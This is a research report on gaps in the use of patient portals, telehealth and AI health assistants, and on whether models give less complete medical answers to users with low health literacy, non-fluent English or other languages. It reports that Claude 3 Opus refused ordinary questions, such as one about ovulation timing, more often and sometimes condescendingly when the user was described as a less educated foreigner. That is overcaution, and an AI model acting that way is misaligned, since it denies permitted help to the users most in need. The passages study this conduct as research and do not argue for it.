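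A patient who doesn't understand a result can write to the clinic, but some groups write far less than others. Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, studied 795,170 people who had a primary care visit in the Mass General Brigham system in 2021. Among English speakers, 44.4% sent at least one message, compared with 17.1% of Spanish speakers and 25.5% of people with another primary language. The share was 45.5% among people with commercial insurance and 28.7% among those on both Medicare and Medicaid, most of whom are poor and either old or disabled.

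The clinics treated the messages they received fairly equally. White patients got a reply within one business day to 68.5% of their message threads and Hispanic patients to 63.9%, and the gap shrank to about 1 percentage point after adjustment for clinic, neighborhood and other factors. There is a larger difference in who replies. In *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages*, Tang, Mishuris and colleagues (2024) found that at Boston Medical Center, which mainly serves low-income patients, an attending physician answered 22.7% of White patients' threads and 16.7% of Black patients' threads. White patients also started an average of 2.8 threads, compared with 1.1 for Black patients. Physicians therefore answered about 63 threads per 100 White patients and 18 per 100 Black patients, a ratio of 3.5. Most of that ratio comes from the difference in how many threads patients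 started, and the rest from how often physicians answered them.

Differences in education explain little of the gap between Black and White patients in messaging their doctors. Among Kaiser Permanente members aged 65 to 85, Black patients were 0.66 times as likely as White patients to have messaged their doctor, according to *Examining Whether Patient Portal and Video Visit Use Differs by Race*. Adjusting for education raised the ratio only to 0.69.

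### Video, telephone and interpreters

Telehealth quickly replaced many office visits during the pandemic, but patients with limited English were less likely to get video visits. *How limited english proficiency impacts patient engagement with telemedicine* (Huang, Geracitano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 American studies. All seven that compared video with telephone found that patients with limited English used less video. Five of the seven that measured overall telehealth use found that these patients used it less, as did five of the seven that compared telehealth with in-person visits.

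The gap in video use between English speakers and patients with limited English varies by place. *Disparities in Use of Video Telemedicine Among Patients With Limited English Proficiency* covers 955,352 primary care telehealth visits in 2020. Patients who needed an interpreter had 34.5% of their visits by video, modestly below the 39.8% for everyone else. One study in Huang and colleagues' review found that Spanish speakers in Portland, Oregon, had only a fifth of English speakers' odds of using video.

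People with limited English also tend to have less schooling, so it is hard to tell which of the two keeps them from using video visits. In a 2021 California survey reported in *Telehealth Experience Among Patients With Limited English Proficiency*, 68% of video users with limited English had not finished high school, compared with 8% of other video users.

People with limited English probably used telehealth less than others for primary care and slightly less for acute care, although *Explaining Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Telehealth Use with Different Levels of English Proficiency* reports the reverse. The paper reports that 43.9% of people with limited English used telehealth, compared with 53.7% of others, but gives them higher rates for primary care (50.0% and 48.1%) and acute care (28.7% and 25.3%). The share of people who used telehealth for primary care can't exceed the share who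 used it at all, so the figures for each type of care must be shares of telehealth users, not of everyone. On this reading, about 22% of all people with limited English used telehealth for primary care, compared with about 26% of others, and about 13% used it for acute care, compared with about 14%.

Studies conflict on whether patients who need interpreters are less likely to use telehealth. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Spanish speakers were less likely than English speakers to have a primary care visit by telehealth. But visits with an interpreter were more likely to be by telehealth, with odds 1.8 times as high for new patients. At a Wisconsin cancer center, patients who needed an interpreter had 0.4 times the odds of a telehealth visit compared with those who didn't. Perhaps the Bay Area clinics could easily add an interpreter to a call and the Wisconsin center couldn't. The Bay Area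 study also measured interpreter use rather than need, and a patient who needs an interpreter may not get one.

The gap in telehealth use between people with limited English and others may have narrowed as telehealth became common. In California surveys from 2015 to 2018, 4.8% of people with limited English had used telehealth in the past year, compared with 12.3% of others, an odds ratio of 0.36. By 2021, the odds ratio had risen to 0.63. Results for 2022 are mixed. At a California cancer center, telehealth use was still 5 percentage points lower among Spanish and Vietnamese speakers through the end of that year, while a national survey found that people with limited English used telehealth more than others did. That survey was online, so it probably missed many of the people least able to manage a video call.

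### Missed diagnoses and health outcomes

Very little direct evidence shows whether these gaps injured anyone. Haessner and colleagues warn that patients with low health literacy may miss abnormal results and be diagnosed late, but the studies they reviewed measured portal use, not delayed diagnoses. Huang and colleagues' review likewise covers how often people used telehealth, not whether clinicians missed more in a phone call with an interpreter than in an office visit. A gap in use leads to a gap in health only if using the technology improves health, and would do so by roughly as much for the people who currently go without it.

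The limited evidence suggests that it does help them. *Capturing the Impact of Patient Portals Based on the Quadruple Aim* describes a study by Lyles and colleagues in which patients who used a portal more began taking their statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) more reliably, regardless of race and ethnicity. According to *Perspectives of Spanish-Speaking Caregivers on Pediatric Patient Portal Use*, adults who prefer a language other than English report greater benefit from reading their doctors' notes than English speakers do, and are about as interested in having a portal. In all of this evidence, portal users may have been more organized or more worried about their health to begin with, which could account for the apparent benefit. Still, if portals help each user about equally, people who don't get access miss out on about as much benefit as users receive.

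### How a tool that works can widen a gap

Public health researchers call this problem intervention-generated inequality. *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* defines it as inequality that arises when an intervention works better for people who were already better off, widening the gap between them and everyone else. The paper summarizes a model by Veinot and colleagues (2018), who locate the problem at four points: who has access to the intervention, who takes it up, who keeps using it, and how well it works for those who do.

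This can happen even when both groups benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 in every 100 people in an advantaged group and 15 in every 100 in a disadvantaged group have a complication each year, and that a new tool halves the risk for anyone who gets through all four stages. If 90% of the advantaged group pass each stage, 66% get the full benefit. If 75% of the disadvantaged group pass each stage, only 32% do. Complications fall to 6.7 per 100 in the advantaged group and 12.6 in the disadvantaged group. Both groups are healthier, but the gap has grown from 5 to 5.9 per 100, and the disadvantaged group's risk has gone from 1.5 to 1.9 times the other's. If the tool reached everybody automatically, the rates would be 5 and 7.5, and the gap would halve to 2.5.

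Some versions of the argument are broader. *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* reports Ceci and Papierno's view that the "haves" gain more from interventions available to everybody. In his "amplification theory," which appears in *Viewing Mobile Health Technology Design Through the Lens of Amplification Theory*, the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama argues that technology multiplies the capacity people already have, and so tends to amplify existing inequality.

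Evidence from dental health suggests that these claims go too far. *Caries Preventive Interventions and Oral Health Inequalities* lists fluoridated water and daily supervised toothbrushing in nursery schools among the measures that can narrow gaps in tooth decay. Fluoridated water is about as universal as an intervention can be, but it requires nothing of the people who drink it. The review also lists a program that combined fluoride, education and toothbrushing among the measures that can widen the gaps. Gaps seem to widen because of the effort and skill a measure requires of each person, not because it is offered to everyone.

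Web-based tools could help people who are poorly served by existing care or leave them out, depending on how much the user has to do. *Web-Based Interventions for Behavior Change and Self-Management* points out that these tools can present complex information in pictures and video for people who read poorly, and can bring therapy to rural Australians who live far from a therapist.

### What narrowed the gaps

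The best-documented success came from simplifying sign-up. In March 2020, the University of California, San Francisco began texting a sign-up link to every adult outpatient without a portal account. Patients no longer needed an access code from their paperwork, though they still had to click the link, confirm their date of birth and zip code, and choose a username and password. *Automatic Enrollment in Patient Portal Systems Mitigates the Digital Divide in Healthcare* (Milanfar, Soulsby and colleagues, 2024) reports that growth in activation then sped up 13-fold among patients who preferred a language other than English. The increase was so large partly because growth had been close to zero. Before the change, activation in this group was growing about a quarter as fast as among English speakers, and afterwards about twice as fast.

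The texts began just as the pandemic was pushing people online, so they can't explain all of the growth. But children's accounts, for which the hospital sent no texts, showed no comparable narrowing by language or ethnicity, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation for the narrowing. The gaps still didn't close within the nine months of follow-up, and Milanfar and colleagues tracked activation, not what patients did afterwards.

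Patients are also more likely to use a portal when a clinician encourages them to. In Richwine's 2024 data, 87% of patients who were offered access and encouraged to use it had logged in, compared with 57% of those who were only offered access. Maini and colleagues found a difference of 19.5 points after adjustment. Clinicians may be encouraging the patients who seem likely to say yes, so the true effect could well be smaller. The room for improvement is also limited, because 89% of people offered access already report encouragement. Even if encouraging the other 11% raised their use by the full 30 points, use among everyone offered access would rise by only about 3 points. The gain would be larger among Black and Hispanic patients, who get less encouragement.

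One-on-one help costs more, but *Feasibility and Effectiveness of an Urgent Care–Community Partnership to Reduce Disparities* says it has the most evidence for increasing portal use in vulnerable groups. This help may need to address more than technical skill. At a community health center in *Barriers to Patient Portal Adoption Among a Bilingual Patient Population*, the two main barriers were a preference for seeing someone in person and worries about privacy.

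Another approach is proxy access, which lets someone else log in for the patient. Richwine reports that the share of caregivers who used the portal of a person they care for rose from 24% in 2020 to 51% in 2024. This could help patients who don't read English or can't use a computer, but only if they have a relative who can. The figures don't show whether proxy access grew fastest among the patients who needed it most.

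Evidence that translation increases portal use is limited. Chen and colleagues counted languages but didn't measure whether a translated login page increased use. *Digital Health Technology Use Among Spanish Speakers in the US*, a review, found lower portal and telehealth use among Spanish speakers in nearly every study. In one of the two exceptions, Spanish speakers had 1.56 times the odds of English speakers of being *new* portal users, as we'd expect if they had started late and were catching up. Translation is surely necessary for people who can't read the page, but it doesn't help those who are never offered access.

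### How far the comparison with assistants holds

AI assistants remove most of the steps that keep people from using portals. Users don't need an invitation or an account created by a hospital, they can use most languages, and there are free versions. A gap in portal use should shrink or reverse with assistants if it arose because some patients weren't offered access, but it should remain if something else about those patients caused it.

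The survey figures fit this prediction fairly well. The raw gaps by insurance and Hispanic ethnicity were about as large in portal offers as in portal use, and both reverse with assistants. In the Pew surveys, uninsured and Hispanic adults used chatbots for health *more* than insured and White adults did. The gaps by education and income were larger in portal use than in offers, and better-educated and richer people are still well ahead in chatbot use. People outside metropolitan areas were about as likely as others to be offered a portal but less likely to use one, and people in hospital deserts also seem to send ChatGPT fewer health messages. Five comparisons between surveys with different questions are weak evidence. But if the pattern holds, people with limited English could be much closer to average in their use of assistants, because they were kept out of portals by missing offers and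 English-only login pages.

Narrowing the gap in use has different consequences for assistants than for portals. People without a portal mainly lose a benefit, while people who don't use an assistant also avoid its errors. In the earlier example, group B's burden stayed close to group A's only because B asked half as many questions. If B asked as many as A, its burden would rise well above A's, even if the answers didn't change.

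Portals and telehealth also involve a clinician. Telehealth patients talk to one directly, and portals show results that a clinician ordered and will normally review. If a patient misreads an abnormal result, the clinic can still call. This protection is limited, because patients now open most results before their clinicians do, and the people who write least to their doctors also get the fewest replies from physicians. But someone with no doctor who asks a chatbot about chest pain doesn't have even this protection.

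Patient portals can also lead people to use AI assistants. KFF found that some people turn to AI because they get test results before they can discuss them with a provider. Portal users are more often insured and college-educated, so errors about lab results may fall more on people in those groups. People without a portal are more likely to ask about a symptom that no clinician has looked at, so an error that leads them to delay care may go uncorrected for longer.

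## Whether limited education or non-fluent English gets a worse answer

The chance that an answer contains a harmful error (E) may be higher for people with little schooling or imperfect English. This is hard to test with real conversations because different groups ask about different things. A group that asks mostly about insulin will get harmful errors more often than one that asks mostly about sunscreen, even if the assistant treats everyone alike.

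Researchers get around this problem with paired prompts. They write one medical question in two or more versions, send each version to the same language model (the system that generates an assistant's answers) and compare the answers. Some researchers change the wording of the question, while others keep the wording and add a few sentences about the person asking. Because the medical need stays the same, any difference between the answers comes from the wording, the stated background or chance. A model can give different answers to the same message, so careful researchers either set the model's randomness to zero or measure how much its answers vary when the message is unchanged.

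Changing the wording of a question measures the effect of sounding more or less health-literate, whatever the writer's actual level. A cardiologist typing in a hurry can sound less literate, and a patient who reads poorly can have a fluent relative write the question. If 70% of people with low health literacy and 30% of everyone else wrote in the "low" way (invented numbers), the gap in answer quality between the two groups would be only 40% of the gap between the two wordings.

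### Accurate answers with less in them

The most relevant test of recent models is the Medical Information Response Audit (*MIRA*; Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *MIRA* started with 60 low-risk health questions on topics such as HPV vaccination, thyroid nodules and cancer screening. Each question had eight versions, which combined two languages (English and Chinese), two registers (formal and colloquial) and two health-literacy signals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the rewriting, and two medically trained co-authors checked all 480 versions. Each version then appeared with every combination of three openings and three framings (no framing, a reference to a medical authority, or a remark that the user knows the model isn't a doctor), for a total of 4,320 prompts.

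In one pair of prompts, for example, the high-literacy version is about the HPV vaccine's "mechanism of immune protection", while the low-literacy version is about how the shot helps "protect the body". Xu and colleagues sent every prompt to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B without any developer instructions, so the consumer apps could behave somewhat differently. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), using a checklist of what the answer should contain.

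The main score measures what Xu and colleagues call "underinformative simplification", which means simplifying the language in a way that drops medical information, such as a threshold, a timeline, a warning sign or a next step. Plain words alone don't count against an answer. The table shows how much each change in the prompt raised or lowered the scores. Positive numbers mean worse answers. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

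| Change in the prompt | Content lost through simplification | Incompleteness | Lack of usable next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high health-literacy wording | +0.117 | +0.099 | +0.078 |
| Colloquial instead of formal | −0.003* | −0.015* | −0.039 |
| Reference to a medical authority | +0.044 | +0.044 | +0.015* |
| "I know you're not a doctor" | +0.035 | +0.016* | +0.039 |
| Chinese instead of English | −0.145 | −0.154 | −0.113 |

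Low-literacy wording made the answers worse on all three measures. It worsened the main score in all five models, by 0.081 to 0.152 in formal English. Chatty wording did not affect the main score. The models almost never refused or buried an answer in disclaimers.

The two medically trained co-authors checked 230 answers for factual errors and found none, which suggests a true error rate below about 1.3%. A test of accuracy alone would therefore have given every model nearly full marks and found no gap between the wordings, because it wouldn't have counted omissions. For example, one checklist says a good answer about folic acid in pregnancy should give both the standard dose, 0.4 mg a day, and the higher dose for high-risk women, 4 to 5 mg. An answer with only the standard dose contains no false statement, but a high-risk woman who follows it takes a tenth of what she needs.

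### Whether so small an effect matters

A rise of 0.117 is about 3% of the distance from the best score to the worst. The average combines many pairs with equal scores and a smaller number with clear differences. The low-literacy version got an answer at least one point worse in 16.7% to 26.1% of pairs, depending on the model, and at least two points worse in 1.25% to 3.43%.

These percentages overstate the disadvantage because they leave out the pairs in which the low-literacy version got a better answer. Xu and colleagues give enough detail to estimate how many there were for GPT-5.4. Of its 2,160 pairs, 510 got worse by exactly one point and 53 by two or more, which adds up to at least 616 points. But the average change was a worsening of 0.158 points, or about 341 points in all, so other pairs must have improved by at least 275 points. If each of those improved by one point, they make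 up about 13% of pairs, and the low-literacy version got a worse answer about twice as often as a better one (26% to 13%). Some of the changes in both directions are probably scoring noise, since GPT-5.4-mini's score differed from a human's by one point on 18% of the answers that people checked.

A one-point loss can be harmless. In one pair about caffeine in pregnancy, GPT-5.4's low-literacy answer omitted the low activity of a fetal enzyme, which hardly matters to someone deciding whether to have a second coffee. A two-point loss tends to be more serious. In a pair about choosing foods with a low glycemic index (a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar), the low-literacy answer omitted both the cutoff of 55 and the reason for it, so the reader couldn't use the answer to check a label.

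If answers to 2% of low-literacy questions omitted something as important as a dose or a warning sign, and answers to the high-literacy versions omitted nothing, E would rise by two percentage points. That would double an error rate of 2% but raise one of 20% by only a tenth. The real increase is almost certainly smaller, because the low-literacy version sometimes gets the better answer and most omissions from low-risk answers wouldn't injure anyone. A ratio like the 1.2 in the earlier invented example seems more plausible than a doubling, but this is a guess because MIRA doesn't measure injuries. The effect could also be larger for urgent symptoms, which Xu and colleagues deliberately left out.

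The choice of model matters more than the wording. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the five, scored 0.65 points worse than GPT-5.4, a gap more than five times the effect of low-literacy wording. If people with less education or money tend to use weaker assistants, that could worsen the answers they get more than the way they write does.

### English and Chinese

Four of the five models gave fuller answers to Chinese prompts than to English ones. GPT-5.4 had the largest advantage, averaging 0.338 points, so the advantage isn't limited to the two models from Chinese companies. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with answers 0.150 points worse in Chinese. Low-literacy wording lowered scores by about as much in either language, so the effects of language and wording add up without making each other worse.

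Xu and colleagues also tested two specialized medical models. Llama3-Med42-8B lost essential content in 45% of its Chinese answers and 24% of its English ones, while HuatuoGPT-3-32B did so in 7% and 9%. So a person with limited English who reads Chinese may do better by asking in Chinese, depending on the model. But Chinese is one of the best-represented languages in training data, so these results are weak evidence about Haitian Creole. Also, if the automated judge scored Chinese more leniently, that would explain part of the gap between HuatuoGPT's Chinese and English results.

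### What the corrective prompt achieved

Xu and colleagues then added an instruction before each question. They told the models to let a user's wording affect the language of an answer but not its medical substance, and to avoid stock disclaimers, empty reassurance and referrals without a reason. With the instruction, the score for lost content improved by 0.184 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 8%), 0.128 for Qwen (6%), 0.06 for Llama and 0.03 for GPT-5.4, but worsened by 0.054 for DeepSeek.

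These are averages over all versions of the questions, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether the gap between high- and low-literacy wording narrowed. If Claude's low-literacy answers improved as much as the rest, they became slightly better than its high-literacy answers had been before, since the wording gap for Claude was about 0.150. But the high-literacy answers would have improved too, so the gap would be unchanged, although both groups would face less harm.

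Some of the DeepSeek answers that scored worse don't seem to give worse advice. In an answer about hives, the instruction led the model to add warning signs and criteria for emergency care but drop the explanation of how immune cells release histamine. The score for lost content went from 1 to 3, although most people with hives would probably be safer with the second answer.

### Typos, hedging and advice to stay home

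MIRA's low-literacy questions are still tidy sentences. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested messier ones in *The Medium is the Message*. They took 61 synthetic messages from cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, and altered each in nine ways without changing the medical facts. Typos and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little experience with computers, hedged wording represented anxious patients, and "colorful" wording, which is informal and dramatic, represented patients who exaggerate. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now old.

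The table shows the results for advice about managing the problem at home. The figures are percentage points above the variation found when the researchers sent the original message again, and an asterisk again marks a result not distinguishable from zero. The last column covers only cases that had a clinician's answer for comparison.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to self-care at home | Changed wrongly to self-care |
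|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0* | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Hedged wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of all nine changes, as published | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Wrong advice to stay home is under-triage, so these results are more directly relevant to injury than MIRA's. The published averages in the last two columns are slightly high, as the nine individual results average 3.8 and 3.6. Typos, one of the two stand-ins for limited English, had the weakest effect on advice to stay home, and dramatic wording had the strongest. Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other changes must have offset the wrong advice to stay home. An accuracy test would therefore miss this gap too.

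Gourabathina and colleagues also had models diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly exam questions, including in conversations with simulated patients. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every type of change they tried, including capital letters and a swap of the patient's gender. The losses were similar across unrelated changes, which suggests that these models were easily thrown off rather than reacting to signs of poor education. The researchers likewise describe the problem as brittleness and don't claim that any particular change will reliably make advice worse.

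*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only the style of the text changed. But the models also recommended self-care less often overall. Their advice to stay home may therefore shift with the wording and still be rarer than a doctor's.

Larger changes in how patients tell their story can reduce accuracy a lot. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient with money and work worries, and that of a patient who speaks through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve small and medium-sized open models (ones anyone can download) answered 63.5% of the clinical versions correctly, but only 54.6% and 53.1% of the two patient versions. Every model did worse on the patient versions, which produced about 26% more errors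 on average. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia denies seeing "phantoms or spirits". Eight of 11 models chose a different dementia, one known for visual hallucinations, apparently because they treated the denied spirits as a symptom.

### A stated education, English level or country

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Few of these questions concern health. The wording of each question stayed the same, but a short biography of the user was placed before it. On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse when the biography described little schooling or imperfect English.

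Many of the biographies are caricatures. In one, a man from a Russian village says "book learning not my strong", which conveys his education, nationality and English at once. A separate test used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
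|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Education made no significant difference to GPT-4's score here, but the score fell by 2 to 3 points with another set of biographies of less educated people. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by 2.4 points for the less educated American and 25.5 for the less educated Iranian, so the combination of limited education and Iranian origin mattered for this model. Llama 3 8B scored lower with any biography than with none, and higher for the less educated American than for the more educated one, which looks more like an effect of the added text than bias against less educated users.

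Refusals explain part of Claude's result, because they count as failures. Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. When a user described as a villager asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, it said this was a personal medical matter to discuss with a doctor, though it answered the same question correctly for other users. MIT News reports that 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language.

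The paper appeared at a conference in January 2026, but the models it tested date from 2023 and 2024. The five models in MIRA hardly ever refused a medical question, so such refusals have probably become much rarer. But MIRA doesn't state anyone's education or nationality, and Claude 3 Opus didn't refuse less educated Americans more often either. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that assistants can now remember personal details from earlier conversations, which makes a stated background more realistic than when users had to type it in each time.

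### Weaker English in writing tasks

The largest study of non-fluent English, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), covers writing tasks, not health questions. The researchers used a model to translate real Chinese requests, such as for help with a letter or a summary, into English at different levels of skill. The resulting dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 versions that vary in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They then gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 open models.

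The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but weak organization and limited vocabulary in a request did tend to reappear in the response. Overall response quality, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-level improvement in an aspect of the request's English. Each aspect has four levels, so going from the worst to the best on just one adds 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

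The less fluent versions may have lost some meaning in translation, since human checkers rated the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving it, so Zhou and colleagues also compared requests with closely similar meanings. Richer content, better vocabulary and cleaner spelling still went with better answers, organization made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse answers. This is reassuring for people whose English is ungrammatical but clear. The results may not apply to health questions, because imitating the user's prose makes sense when the model is helping with a letter but not when it is answering a question about a dose.

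### Why the answers differ

The model may infer from the wording that the user has little expertise and then simplify too far. Xu and colleagues suggest this explanation for MIRA but don't claim to have shown it. The paired biographies are good evidence that something like this happened in Claude 3 Opus, because the question and the biography's style stayed the same while the stated education changed. Jad Kabbara, a co-author of the biography study, told MIT News that training may reward a model for withholding information from people it might misinform.

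*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found related effects without giving the models a biography of the user. Kearney and colleagues placed real people's earlier conversations before identically worded questions about whether a symptom needs medical attention. Llama 3 70B's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on almost half of the questions. That share is probably inflated, because the researchers chose questions on which the models were unsure, and some users may have stated their identity. Both models tested were less likely to recommend care to older people but more likely to recommend it to most non-White groups than to White users, so the differences did not always go against disadvantaged groups.

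Another explanation is that models mirror the user's style. FABLE supports this for organization and vocabulary. Some of Claude 3 Opus's odder replies also fit. For example, it answered the Russian villager in broken English and wrote about life in "my village", apparently playing the villager instead of judging the user. But MIRA is evidence against mirroring as the full explanation, since colloquial wording did not make answers less informative.

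The message may also contain less information or a simpler request. A person who asks how a vaccine helps protect the body has not clearly asked for its immune mechanism, but MIRA scores the answers to both versions of the question against the same checklist. Part of the 0.117 could therefore come from models sensibly answering a simpler question. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that missing details affect some models more than others, and describes GPT-4o as stable when parts of a patient's case were missing. Real patients leave out far more details than these rewritten questions do.

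Singh and colleagues provide the best test of whether missing information is enough to explain the gap. In 84 of their retellings in the voice of patients with money worries, the model that wrote the retelling also attached the complete original case. The models that answered these had every original fact but still scored 6.8 points lower than on the clinical versions, so missing facts can't explain that difference. Across all 1,000 cases, the gap was 8.9 points. The extra story could still have distracted the models, and the voice may not be the only cause, because the patients' versions were also over twice as long and were generated at a more random setting.

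The remedies they tried also suggest that the problem lies in how the models read patients' stories. Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap, and it did so by making answers to the clinical version worse. When each model first rewrote the patient's story as a clinical summary and answered from that, the gap halved and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. So the models could extract the facts, but often didn't use them well when they answered directly. However, 34% of the summaries of patients' stories gave an age that the patient hadn't stated, which could lead to a wrong dose.

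None of these experiments shows which explanation accounts for MIRA's result in current models. Part of the result may simply reflect models' sensitivity to changes in wording. In English, a reference to a medical authority worsened the main score by 0.116, nearly the same amount as low-literacy wording did, although citing the American Diabetes Association's guidelines is unlikely to suggest that a user lacks knowledge. A direct test would add a stated education level to MIRA's technical questions, and an explicit request for thresholds and warning signs to its simple ones. If the request closed the gap, the simple questions probably got worse answers just because they requested less information.

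### Whether simpler answers serve these readers better

A reader with low health literacy may get more from four plain sentences than from a full page they don't finish. MIRA doesn't rule this out, because Xu and colleagues scored the text of the answers without testing whether anyone understood or used them. Other evidence on simplification has the same weakness. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), 45 of 49 responses indicated willingness to use a tool that explains diabetes in plainer language, but people can be willing to use such a tool and still misunderstand its explanations.

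Health advice can be put in simple language without losing much substance. Assistants made few errors when they simplified the leaflets in Will and colleagues' study. "Go to the emergency room if your face droops or you can't lift one arm" is easy to read and has everything the reader needs to act. Disadvantaged users also don't always get simpler text. In *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025), Llama 3 8B answered questions from patients of stated sex, age and ethnicity, and it gave Indigenous and intersex patients longer advice that was harder to read. For someone with low health literacy, that would be worse than a short answer with the essentials in it.

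The objection is partly right, because some of what MIRA counts as a loss is probably harmless or even helpful. An answer that drops the biochemistry but keeps the dose, the warning signs and the point at which to seek help would probably serve most readers better, whatever their education. But a reader who gets no next step is worse off however clear the rest of the answer is, and someone with low health literacy is less likely to notice that it's missing. MIRA's score for usable next steps is therefore a better guide to harm than its main score. Low-literacy wording worsened the next-steps score by 0.078, about two thirds as much as it worsened the main score.

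## Health answers in languages other than English

People with limited English can get health answers from an assistant by asking in their own language, asking in imperfect English, or having it translate an English document, such as a hospital's discharge instructions. Imperfect English seems to make answers somewhat worse, mainly when the message contains less information. The other two methods work much better in some languages than in others.

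### Questions in another language

Models learn a language mostly from text on the internet, so they tend to be weaker in "low-resource" languages, which have little of it. According to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), Jin and colleagues compared answers in other languages with English reference answers in 2024 and concluded that it was "Better to Ask in English". That advice is mostly out of date for the strongest current models and the most widely written languages.

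The best recent evidence is *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test with the same 1,000 items in nine languages. Two medical experts per language corrected the machine translations of the English originals. Of the 600 items with fixed answers, half are exam questions and half are about how two medical statements are related. The table shows the percentage that five of the 14 models got right, averaged over the six sets of questions and calculated from the published results.

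| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 84 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 87 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | 88 | 85 | 86 | 85 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 63 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 | 81 | 77 | 80 | 66 | 30 |

GPT-5.4 did as well in Spanish as in English, and differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. In Zulu, its error rate was about 1.4 times its English rate, while Claude Opus 4.8's was nearly double and Llama 3.3 70B's was triple. On the questions with three possible answers, Llama got 31% right in Zulu, about what guessing would achieve. The test classes both Zulu and Thai as low-resource, but models lost no more accuracy in Thai than in Chinese, so the label only roughly predicts how much accuracy they lose.

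Translation could account for part of the gap between English and Zulu scores. When experts corrected the machine translations, Zulu scores changed by an average of 5.8 points, up or down, which is about as large as GPT-5.4's whole gap. Any flaws the experts missed could also affect the scores.

In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages and found that nearly all had marked gaps in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. *HealMed* took most of its translations from their dataset, so the two findings are not independent. Yang, Li and colleagues also trained small models on medical text in many languages, which raised scores in low-resource languages by as much as threefold. A lack of suitable training data therefore seems to cause much of the gap, at least in small models.

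Spanish is by far the most common language in US homes after English, so most US residents with limited English probably lose little accuracy by asking a leading assistant in their own language. An average for the whole group could hide much larger problems in less common languages. If the assistant's error rate were the same as in English for 90% of the group and three times as high for the other 10%, the group's overall error rate would be only 1.2 times that of English speakers.

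*HealMed* also had ten models answer 400 open questions, which is harder to do well than picking the right option in an exam. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for completeness, agreement with a reference answer, medical consensus, appropriateness and safety. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.10 in English, 4.57 in Chinese, 4.30 in Swahili and 4.23 in Zulu. As in MIRA, it did better in Chinese than in English. Weaker models did far worse in low-resource languages. Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 4.15 in English but 2.06 in Zulu. Across all ten models, 31% of Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages, and 22.5% scored low for safety.

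Medical experts rescored 45 answers per language in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The automated grader was 0.44 points stricter than the experts in Chinese and 0.76 points stricter in Japanese, and it matched them in Thai. Lenient grading therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's high score in Chinese, although the grader could have been even stricter in English, which the experts didn't rescore. They didn't rescore Swahili or Zulu either, so GPT-5.4's good Zulu score comes only from the automated grader, which is another AI model.

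### The same question, different advice

An assistant can have similar average scores in different languages and still give different advice. Bui and colleagues cite Schlicht and colleagues (2025), who found substantial inconsistencies between health answers in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They also describe an experiment by Xu and Hu (2026) in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe, and produced more stigmatizing text, when the prompts were in Chinese. Underestimating depression could easily lead an assistant to recommend less urgent care than someone needs. GPT-4o is an old model, but a test of medical knowledge might not detect this problem in a newer one.

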